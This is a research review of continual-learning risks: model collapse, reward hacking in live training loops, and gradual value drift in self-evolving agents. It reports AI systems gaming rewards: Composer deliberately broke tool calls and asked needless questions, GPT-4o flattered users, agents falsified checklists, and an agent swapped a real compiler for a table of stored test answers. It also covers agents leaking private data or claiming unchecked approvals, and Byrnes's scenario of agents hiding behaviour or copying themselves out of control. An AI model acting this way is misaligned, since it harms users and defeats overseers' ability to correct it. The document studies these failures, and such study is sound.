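A model that learns only from its own outputs gets no new information, whereas a recommender at least gets some from people's reactions. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied how models decline when each generation trains on text or images from the one before, which they call model collapse. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Later, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary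 much less.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the original examples, and each generation produces a thousand examples for the next. The chance that the phrase doesn't appear in the first batch is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Once it is missing, no later generation can learn it, so the loss is a trap in the sense used earlier. Models that are too simple for the data or poorly fitted to it add further errors.

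Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. Later generations predicted real text less well. They tended to produce sentences to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also produced some that it would never have written. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

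Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the alarming results come from throwing old data away. In practice, new text joins the old on the internet. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where each model learns from noisy answers that earlier models gave. With $\sigma^2$ for the noise, $d$ for the number of inputs and $T$ for the number of examples per generation, the error after $n$ generations is

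$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

After 20 generations, the squared error is 20 times its first value if each generation's data replace the previous data, but only 1.6 times if the data accumulate. With replacement, all the earlier error carries over and each generation adds an equal amount. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of them, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error as the first generation's.

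Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters showed the same pattern. Error stayed level or fell when generated children's stories were added to the existing data, and rose when they replaced it. Using a larger set of purely synthetic stories did not prevent the rise, so the benefit of accumulation did not come from quantity alone. With images of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

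### Where the collapse dispute stands

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that larger datasets eventually stop improving the model. In the paper's regression model, a fixed share $p$ of synthetic data adds an error roughly proportional to $p^2$, and more data of the same mixture does not remove it. At 1%, this error is about one ten-thousandth of the error that purely synthetic data would add, so a model can collapse in this sense while still being very good.

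The two sides were therefore partly using different definitions of model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. In one disputed case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. This is collapse if any increase in error counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. The group, which includes Schaeffer from the accumulation paper, considers the catastrophic predictions unrealistic because they assume that developers delete old data. It still regards the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

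Some researchers doubt that accumulating data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that it only delays collapse, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation needs further mathematical conditions to work.

The most recent result concerns what happens when fresh real data keep arriving but nobody can tell them from synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, repeatedly fitted a normal distribution to such a growing mixture. If $\alpha_t$ is the synthetic share of the batch in round $t$, and all batches are the same size, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

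$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1-\alpha_t}{t} = \infty.$$

Any fixed share of real data, however small, meets this condition. A share that shrinks like $1/\log t$ also meets it, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not.

Convergence can be extremely slow, though. With a fixed synthetic share $\alpha$, round $t$ multiplies the existing error in the mean by about $1-(1-\alpha)/t$, which approaches 1 as $t$ grows. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the typical error takes about four times as much data, the same as with real data alone. If 90% is synthetic, the formula implies about 1,000 times as much. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still see a use for detecting and removing synthetic data. Their experiments with an image generator fitted the theory.

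Synthetic data are not harmful in themselves. In the networks of models that *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses, a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing, as long as all its sources are stable. The language models in the previous section that learned from their own attempts do not show that a model can avoid collapse using only its own outputs, because an outside reward decided which attempts to reinforce.

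A continual learner's old data can become outdated because the learner changes the people it learns from. These studies mostly leave this out, since they measure error against a fixed truth, so a real example from the first generation is as informative as a new one. A recommender's old clicks, however, describe viewers as they were before its recommendations influenced them. Old data can still make retraining more stable. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone, though that stable point may still be a bad one.

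## Reward hacking in a loop that keeps running

Retraining can settle on a poor model even when its measure of success is sound. If the measure is faulty, an agent's score can keep rising while the agent gets worse at what its designers wanted. To define this exactly, let $\hat R$ be the reward that the agent receives and $R^*$ a reward that would fully capture the designers' purpose. Write $J_{\hat R}(\pi)$ and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ for what policy $\pi$ can expect to earn under each. A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is reward hacking if

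$$J_{\hat R}(\pi') > J_{\hat R}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

Some studies report higher rates because they also count changes that raise the measured reward but leave performance on the true objective unchanged. Hacking is hard to rule out in principle. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that almost no proxy reward is safe from it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, objects to using the term "reward hacking" too loosely. When a released chatbot lies to a user, there is normally no reward for it to hack, because its training is over. It may have learned to lie because lying earned reward in training, which would count as reward hacking, but its behaviour after release can't show whether that happened. An agent that learns from live reward is still in training while people use it, so the distinction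 between training and use disappears.

Episodic learners also hack their rewards. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. In such a case, developers can rewrite the reward and train a new agent on an identical game. A continual learner hacks its reward in the environment where it works, and its next update starts from the policy that learned the hack.

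### A reward that worked only with episodes

In the Hopper experiment from the first section, Farrahi and Mahmood removed the boundary between episodes without changing the reward, and the robot learned to dive, fall and dive again. A hypothetical example shows why the reward stopped working. Suppose standing still earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, while diving earns 3 points per step for 10 steps, after which the robot falls and the simulator instantly stands it up.

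| Policy | Return of one episode | Average reward | Average reward with a penalty of 500 per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Dive | 30 | 3 | −47 |

The diving robot loses 990 further steps of reward when its fall ends an episode. In a continuing run, it loses no reward by falling, so diving earns three times as much as standing.

The constant point that Hopper pays for each step without a fall behaves differently in the two settings. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the return of a $T$-step episode and the average over $h$ steps as follows:

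$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R_t+c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t + cT, \qquad \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}(R_t+c) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}R_t + c.$$

In an episode, $T$ depends on how long the robot stays up, so the constant rewards survival. In a continuing run, every policy receives the constant, so it cancels out when policies are compared. The actual reward leaves out the point on the step when the robot falls, but this is too small a difference to matter. Farrahi and Mahmood therefore removed the constant and penalized falls directly.

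Raising the discount factor would not have helped here, because a fall does not reduce later reward, so diving is the better policy at every discount factor. By contrast, the delivery robot in the first section stopped favouring the reckless policy once its discount factor was high enough, because breaking its leg lost it all later reward.

Even with a penalty for falling, the agent may still earn more from behavior that leads to falls. In the example, any penalty above 20 makes diving worse than standing. But suppose the robot found a gait that earns 3 points per step and ends in a fall every 300 steps. With the penalty of 500, it would average $3 - 500/300 \approx 1.33$ points per step, still more than it gets for standing. Farrahi and Mahmood chose a penalty for each robot, using 100 for a two-legged walker and 50 for both a four-legged robot and a humanoid. With these changes, the continuing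 agents did about as well as episodic ones on all the tasks tested.

The hack also depended on someone lifting the robot back to standing after it dived. Otherwise, its first dive could have been an irreversible mistake.

### Retraining a coding model from its users

Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions about every five hours, as described in the first section. Jackson and colleagues are unusually frank about how the model hacked its reward in live use. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and because the cycle is short, almost all of them come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to carry a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with recent data, the reward is noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

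In the comparison on live users, edits lasted slightly more often, fewer users sent dissatisfied replies, and latency was 10.3% lower. These figures can't rule out hacking, because a model can improve some of them by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose users keep 80 of a model's 100 edits. If the model stops attempting the 20 riskiest, of which users would have kept 8, users keep 72 of the remaining 80. The share of edits that last rises from 80% to 90%, although users get less done. Cursor's account doesn't indicate that this explains the gain, but Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits.

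Composer had also learned to make invalid tool calls. It often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. The model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Suppose success scores 1 point and failure scores −1. An attempt with probability $p$ of success scores $2p-1$ on average, which is −0.4 when $p = 0.3$. A discarded example counts as 0, so an invalid call scores better than an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below one half.

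Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could have produced them without the model planning anything. Examples with broken calls were discarded and so changed no weights, which means training didn't reward those calls directly. But it penalized failed attempts with valid calls, making such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1, other outputs had to become more likely, and no penalty kept broken calls from being among them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now earns −1, which is never better than trying.

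In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not count against it. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalise questions. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Staff monitoring the model saw the share of responses with edits fall steeply, and changed the reward until that share stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

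Both hacks could have arisen in a simulator, but in the live loop paying customers got the broken calls and needless questions, and their reactions became the data for the next version.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI updated the model periodically rather than continuously. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates in the year after GPT-4o's launch, each with new training and a review before release. But user ratings of past replies shaped the new model, so the case is relevant to any learner that takes its reward from its users.

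OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A small shift in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has weight $w$ and approval has weight $1-w$, the honest reply wins only when

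$$0.8w + 0.6(1-w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1-w),$$

that is, when $w$ is above 0.6. Lowering $w$ from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves the honest reply ahead, but lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 reverses the order. The numbers are invented, but they show how a reward can tolerate one adjustment and then fail after another of the same size.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

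In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's flattery to giving short-term feedback too much weight. A thumbs-up on one reply doesn't measure how the user will feel after months of such replies, much as a recommender's clicks per visit don't measure next month's viewing. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happens in general.

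### Hacking with fixed weights

An agent can learn to hack a score without any change to its weights if it keeps the results of earlier attempts in its context. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "in-context reward hacking". In the paper's example, a language model is used to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

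Pan and colleagues distinguish two processes. In output refinement, the model keeps revising what it produces, as with the tweets. In policy refinement, feedback changes how the model goes about the task. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account lacks funds might respond to the error message by moving money from another account without asking. They point out that tests on a fixed set of questions miss both processes, because the model's actions don't affect what it sees next.

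McKee-Reid and colleagues measured how much such feedback matters. In one of their tasks, a model can get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looks complete. After each attempt, the model saw its reward. If the reward was too low, the model had to reflect on how to improve and then start the task over, with all its earlier attempts still in the context.

GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs that allowed repeated attempts and reflection. Extra tries alone can't easily explain this. Zero cases in 10,000 attempts puts the chance per attempt below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, so ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist in at most 0.3% of runs. With repeated attempts and reflection, stronger models reached rates of up to 97%, although GPT-4o, for instance, falsified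 the checklist in only 0.2% of single attempts.

The tasks make hacking look more common than it would be elsewhere, since no honest approach could earn a high reward. The models are also old. No model edited its own reward function, the most extreme hack available, through reflection alone. GPT-4o mini did so only after McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained it on its successful hacks from easier tasks. These edits were rare, and appeared in two of the three training runs that had used reflection to find the hacks and in none of the three that had used single attempts.

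*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) analyses in-context hacking in multi-turn coding and, to reduce it, adds deliberately altered records of past attempts to the training data.

### How code changes over a hundred steps

A coding agent that keeps improving the same program carries its mistakes forward in the code, even if its weights and context are reset. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, followed such agents for 100 steps. At each step, the agents proposed changes, ran a public evaluation and selected versions that scored well.

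In 43 of the tasks, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The public score was the kernel's speed in isolation, and a hidden score measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model. In the other ten, the agent had to improve algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. The public score covered a few test cases, and the hidden score covered all of them. The study counted a result as hacking if the public score improved and the hidden one did not.

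| Model | Rate on GPU kernels | Rate on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of public successes and the share of real ones grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This is probably because the agents found most of the genuine improvements early, so later steps had little left to select except changes that only helped the public score.

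These rates overstate cheating in the everyday sense. Some of the hacks were cheating, such as switching off the calculations that training needs. But the study also counts a kernel as hacking if it is really faster but doesn't speed up a full training run because something else is the bottleneck.

It also tested whether agents could curb their own hacking. At some steps, the agent reviewed its history for signs of hacking, and any warning went into its later instructions. On kernels, a review after every new public record cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. On algorithms, the same rule raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews after a random 15% of steps helped on kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason why only 15% would work, so some of the benefit may be chance.

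The later SpecBench study asked agents to build larger programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. In the most extreme case, an agent was asked to write a C compiler. Early in the search it wrote a real one, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the table scored higher, the search kept it over the real compiler.

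Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together, which may reflect a lack of skill more than hacking. The worst gaps between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap. Better visible tests helped in some cases. Tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

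By contrast, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) reports less reward hacking in agents whose controlling code had been automatically rewritten over many rounds. On GPU kernel tasks, the original agent hacked in 55% of cases, a descendant in 39% and a later descendant in 32%. The human-designed agent hacked in 39%. There were only 38 test cases, so the drop from 55% to 32% is about nine cases, and the results can't show which rewrites caused it.

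The two results are compatible. In the first study, each agent spent 100 steps optimising one flawed score. In the second, agents were selected on other tasks, using a score that the researchers had separated from the signal an agent optimises within a task. A trick that worked only on a single task's score would therefore have given an agent little advantage. This suggests that hacking grows with the pressure to optimise a particular faulty measure, and that self-improvement doesn't have to increase it.

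### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a bigger risk of hacking, because the model can exploit every part of the system that turns behaviour into reward. But they argue that hacks are more likely to be caught. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so each attempted hack effectively reveals a bug in the system.

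Users can reveal what a test suite leaves out. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that an AI model had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs, which it accepted because the standard suite contained only valid ones. A programmer who made an ordinary mistake would soon have encountered this problem. But the hidden tests found it too, so simulated training can also have an outside check.

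Users can only object to a hack they notice. A failed tool call is easy to see. A clarifying question looks reasonable to the user who gets it, and the pattern shows up only in statistics from thousands of conversations. Flattery can even look like good service. Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, which is too early to reflect features that fail only when someone combines them a month later.

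Users' annoyance can discourage a reward hack only if it affects the reward. The hack with broken tool calls worked because Cursor discarded those examples before training, so the annoyance they caused never affected the reward. More dissatisfied users would not have helped, because their examples would have been discarded too.

Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but in reward hacking the reward fails to capture what users want. It is also unclear which wants should count. GPT-4o's users approved of flattering replies when they rated them one at a time, but many would presumably not have chosen a flatterer as an adviser.

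A reward hack is useful as a bug report only if someone reads it. Cursor's staff found both hacks and rewrote the reward. Otherwise the loop would have kept reinforcing them, as Jackson and colleagues say of the falling edit rate. The GPT-4o case supports the bug-report argument in one respect, since two days of wide use exposed a problem that weeks of preparation had missed. There too, people outside the training process interpreted the signs and decided what to do. The known cases are also only those that somebody caught, so they are little help in estimating how many hacks go unnoticed. If dissatisfied users leave, the remaining feedback comes from people who mind the hack less, which is an auto-induced shift like those described in the previous section.

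### A reward that learns from its users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose making this kind of repair part of the learning system. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They want rewards to come from measurable consequences, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, because a person who judges an action in advance may not recognise a strategy better than any they know.

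One fixed measurement would make a poor goal, so in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and combine the available measurements to suit the user's aim. If the user wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback about the user's satisfaction would then help to adjust how the network combines them.

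Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. In a simple version, let $g_i(t)$ be measurement $i$ at time $t$, $w_i$ its weight in the reward, and $F(\pi)$ the user's satisfaction with policy $\pi$. The agent solves the lower problem and the reward function the upper one:

$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \sum_i w_i\, g_i(t)\right], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_{w}\ F(\pi_w).$$

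A little human feedback at the upper level could then guide a lot of learning at the lower one. Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit, because trial and error can correct a bad reward step by step. In a well-known thought experiment, an agent with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole world to do so. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the agent's reward long before that. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that agents with long-term goals give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

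At Cursor, staff did the work of the upper level by hand. Automating it would make repairs faster, but would also let the system optimise satisfaction directly, and GPT-4o's training shows that approval can also be hacked. Without resets, testing a set of weights is also harder, because the system has to let the agent act on it and see how the user reacts. A bad set wastes one episode in a simulator, but here it affects a real person, and those effects can't be reset.

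The idea has since attracted investment. In January, Kahn (2026) reported that David Silver, a longtime Google DeepMind researcher, had left to found Ineffable Intelligence. In April, the British fund Sovereign AI (2026) announced that it was backing the company, which the fund describes as building systems that learn continuously.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give such agents safe motives, agrees that they may become extremely capable, but argues that the proposed reward would not make them safe. He mainly objects to the rewards that the upper level can choose from. An agent that pursued any mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps with enough skill would have reason to coerce the user into exercising, or to tamper with the tracker. Every other mixture has similar problems, so a clever method for picking among them doesn't help.

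This assumes that the reward only combines measurements. Silver and Sutton's network also takes in the agent's conversations with the user, so it might learn to penalise coercion. How well that worked would depend largely on whether the agent could fool the network. Byrnes expects this kind of repair to run into trouble too, because a capable agent that is forbidden one bad strategy will find the nearest one that is still allowed. In his follow-up essay *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, will return as a serious problem in future systems because their designers will write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

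His second objection is that such an agent normally chooses among plans using a learned estimate of their value, which the reward corrects only after the agent has acted. That is soon enough for most mistakes. Byrnes notes that continual learning even helps here, because a situation stops being unfamiliar once the agent has been in it and learned from the result. The exceptions are situations the agent deliberately avoids and actions nobody can undo. If an agent copies itself to computers outside its developers' control, a negative reward afterwards comes too late.

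The third is that a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction. At present, developers who see bad behaviour change the reward or the training and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But an agent that plans well in the real world would treat a change to its reward as an obstacle to its current goal. It might hide its behaviour until nobody could stop it.

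Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X soon after the objection appeared. Silver and Sutton's chapter also offers a partial answer, that the physical world slows agents down. A drug trial takes time however clever its designer is, and this may give people time to react. Agents that work mostly on computers are slowed less, and the delay doesn't help people react to an agent that conceals what it is doing.

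Another reply is that developers can't sell agents that cheat, so commercial pressure may force them to solve reward hacking before agents become very powerful. Zhao and colleagues offer some support for this. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest had a gap. Byrnes answers that commercial pressure removes the cheating that customers notice, and he worries about agents that can hide their cheating from customers.

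Cursor's repairs and OpenAI's rollback are compatible with both views. In each case the bad behaviour was visible, and there is no sign that the model tried to prevent the correction. Byrnes predicts this for systems at that level of capability. His argument about more capable agents depends on how well they can plan and what goals they develop, which neither case tested.

Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but he says no one has found one. One partial remedy is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, so the agent gains nothing from elaborate schemes. He considers this too limiting because it gives up the long-term planning that attracted Silver and Sutton to such agents.

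## Gradual drift in behaviour and goals

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour or goals that builds up over many updates, each of which looks harmless. Cursor's staff noticed that Composer was avoiding risky edits because the share of replies with edits fell steeply. They might have missed a slower decline.

Suppose an assistant used to ask before it sent an email and, after a year of updates, seldom does. One test for forgetting is to tell it to start asking again. If it can no longer work out which emails need approval, it has lost a skill, but if it asks as well as before, only its habits have changed. The change is reward hacking if skipping the question raised the assistant's scores while serving its users worse. Reward hacking can arise in a single update, but it is also drift if it develops slowly, because drift describes how a change came about.

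The users may also have wanted the change, perhaps because they approved so many emails unread that the question had become a nuisance. Continual learning is meant to produce this kind of adaptation. A log of the assistant's behaviour isn't enough to tell it apart from harmful drift, so someone has to judge whether the new behaviour is better.

People can disagree about that judgement. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on an AI safety forum, discusses value systematisation, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to treat its separate values as special cases of one simpler, broader value. For instance, an agent might start with ordinary rules against cruelty to people and pets, conclude over months of work that all suffering matters equally, and begin to steer users who ask for recipes away from meat. Some people would call this moral progress,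 and others would say the agent had stopped doing its job. The post notes that similar reasoning could lead to mass murder as a way to end all suffering. Asking the agent doesn't settle this, because an agent whose values have changed will judge by its new values.

### How small steps add up

Let $x_t$ be the distance between an agent's behaviour at step $t$ and the behaviour its developers tested, for example how much more readily it shares private details. Each update adds a random amount $\xi_t$, which averages zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1, and a constant bias $b$. Something may also remove a fraction $k$ of the existing deviation at every step:

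$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + b + \xi_t$$

| After 10,000 steps | Nothing removes the deviation ($k=0$) | Each step removes a tenth ($k=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread from random updates | 100 | 2.3 |
| Shift from a bias of 0.1 per step | 1,000 | 1 |

Without removal, the random updates partly cancel, and their spread grows as $\sqrt{t}$. If each step removes a tenth of the accumulated shift, the variance $v$ settles where $v = 0.9^2 v + 1$, which gives $v \approx 5.3$ and a spread of about 2.3. The bias adds up to 1,000 without removal, but with it the resulting shift stops growing at 1, where removing a tenth cancels the next 0.1.

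A small bias is easy to miss early on. If the bias in each update is a tenth the size of the random part, a tester who measured every update exactly would need about 400 of them before the average stood two standard errors above zero. By then the agent would have shifted by about 40 times the size of the random part of one update. An episodic learner can also drift during training, but its training ends, and developers can then test the frozen result.

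How much a real agent drifts therefore depends on whether something pulls it back. In conversations, something seems to. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had language models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had the same goal and history. They then fitted a line to the changes,

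$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence and $b$ is now the slope of the line. A negative slope means that large divergences tend to shrink, and the level at which they settle is $-a/b$. For one small Llama model, that level was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal lowered it to 17.6.

This evidence is limited because the conversations lasted about ten turns and the weights never changed, so a slow trend had no time to appear. Random measurement noise also makes the slope look negative, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one.

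*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if a self-evolving agent loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation and nothing corrects the loss, it will have lost about 40% after 50 generations, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$. If each generation also repaired a tenth of the missing compliance, compliance would settle at about 91%. According to the survey, the drift is likely to be away from safety, because safety measures reduce performance, and selection for performance removes whatever reduces it.

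The bias may also depend on the values a model already has. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security, and found that agents break some kinds of instruction much more readily than others. The paper lists the model's existing values, pressure from the environment and a growing context as likely causes.

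### Less caution after harmless practice

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested for such a bias in self-evolving agents. These agents changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the fixed sequence of steps an agent follows).

The change in weights came closest to drift as defined here. Two models trained for 200 steps on their attempts at coding problems they had invented. Shao and colleagues tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps and found that the share of safe responses gradually declined. They report that this can happen even when the self-made training data contain nothing openly harmful.

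Memory greatly weakened a coding agent's refusals, even though its weights were fixed. Over three rounds, the agent distilled strategies from its work on ordinary software bugs. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies, and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases. The comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so it can't show whether these particular strategies mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

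In another test, a simulated customer service agent changed abruptly. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the episode in its memory. By round 60 it was granting refunds that it should have refused. This looks more like a sudden reward hack than drift, and a monitor for slow trends would have given no warning. The evidence is weak because each check used only ten test questions.

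The workflow result shows how an agent can become less safe without any change in its goals. A program spent 20 rounds redesigning a coding agent's workflow to solve more problems. The best version wrote three drafts and picked one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step selected for detailed answers. If each draft independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. Always picking an answer over a refusal could therefore explain nearly the whole drop, although drafts for the same request are not independent.

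Increased skill may explain some of the decline in other studies too. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) let agents refine written procedures on harmless tasks and kept the revisions that worked best. After 100 steps, the agents did 9.6 percentage points better on harmless tasks but also carried out more harmful requests. One suggested reason is that better procedures help with any request, harmful or not. An agent that now completes a harmful task it used to fail at is more dangerous, but not necessarily more willing to attempt it.

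Simple repairs helped only partly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### The same assistant with and without updates

Before-and-after comparisons can't show whether a particular failure came from the agent's updates or from chance. The benchmark *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) addressed this by running each self-evolving agent alongside a copy that could not change itself.

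The agents were personal assistants to a fictional woman, with access to 89 files of her email, finances, health records and other data. The weights stayed fixed, and the agents learned in two stages. In the reflection stage, an agent wrote down lessons from its work and the feedback on it. In the promotion stage, it turned those lessons into lasting changes. Each agent could rewrite only one of three things:

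- its controller files, which hold its standing instructions and are always in its context;
- its memory procedures, which determine what it keeps, retrieves and condenses;
- its tools and skills, which are reusable programs and procedures.

Each of the 48 task sequences began with five tasks from which the agent could learn. The agent got up to three attempts at each, with feedback on whether it had succeeded. Das and colleagues then switched off the updates and gave both agents five safety tests, each of which an agent could complete safely. The agents never saw their safety scores.

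In one case, an agent running on Grok 4.3 learned from insurance paperwork to include membership and group numbers in every administrative task, and saved this as a permanent rule. Its user later asked for a casual note telling a friend that she might be late for dinner, and also asked for the insurance numbers and "specific banking details". The agent put her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance in the note, while a copy of the agent without the updates kept them private. Because the user had asked for such details, the example shows an agent that has become too obedient as much as one that has misapplied a rule.

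Another agent, running on Kimi K2.5, changed its instructions so that "approval needed" meant it should assume the usual authority. It then drafted an email telling a supplier's coordinator that internal approvals were complete, although it had not checked them.

Across three models, the self-evolving agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unchanging copies. But they failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the copies failed none.

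| Group | Failures in 240 safety tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that rewrote tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |
| Agents that rewrote controller files | 93 | 38.8% |
| Agents that rewrote memory procedures | 89 | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |

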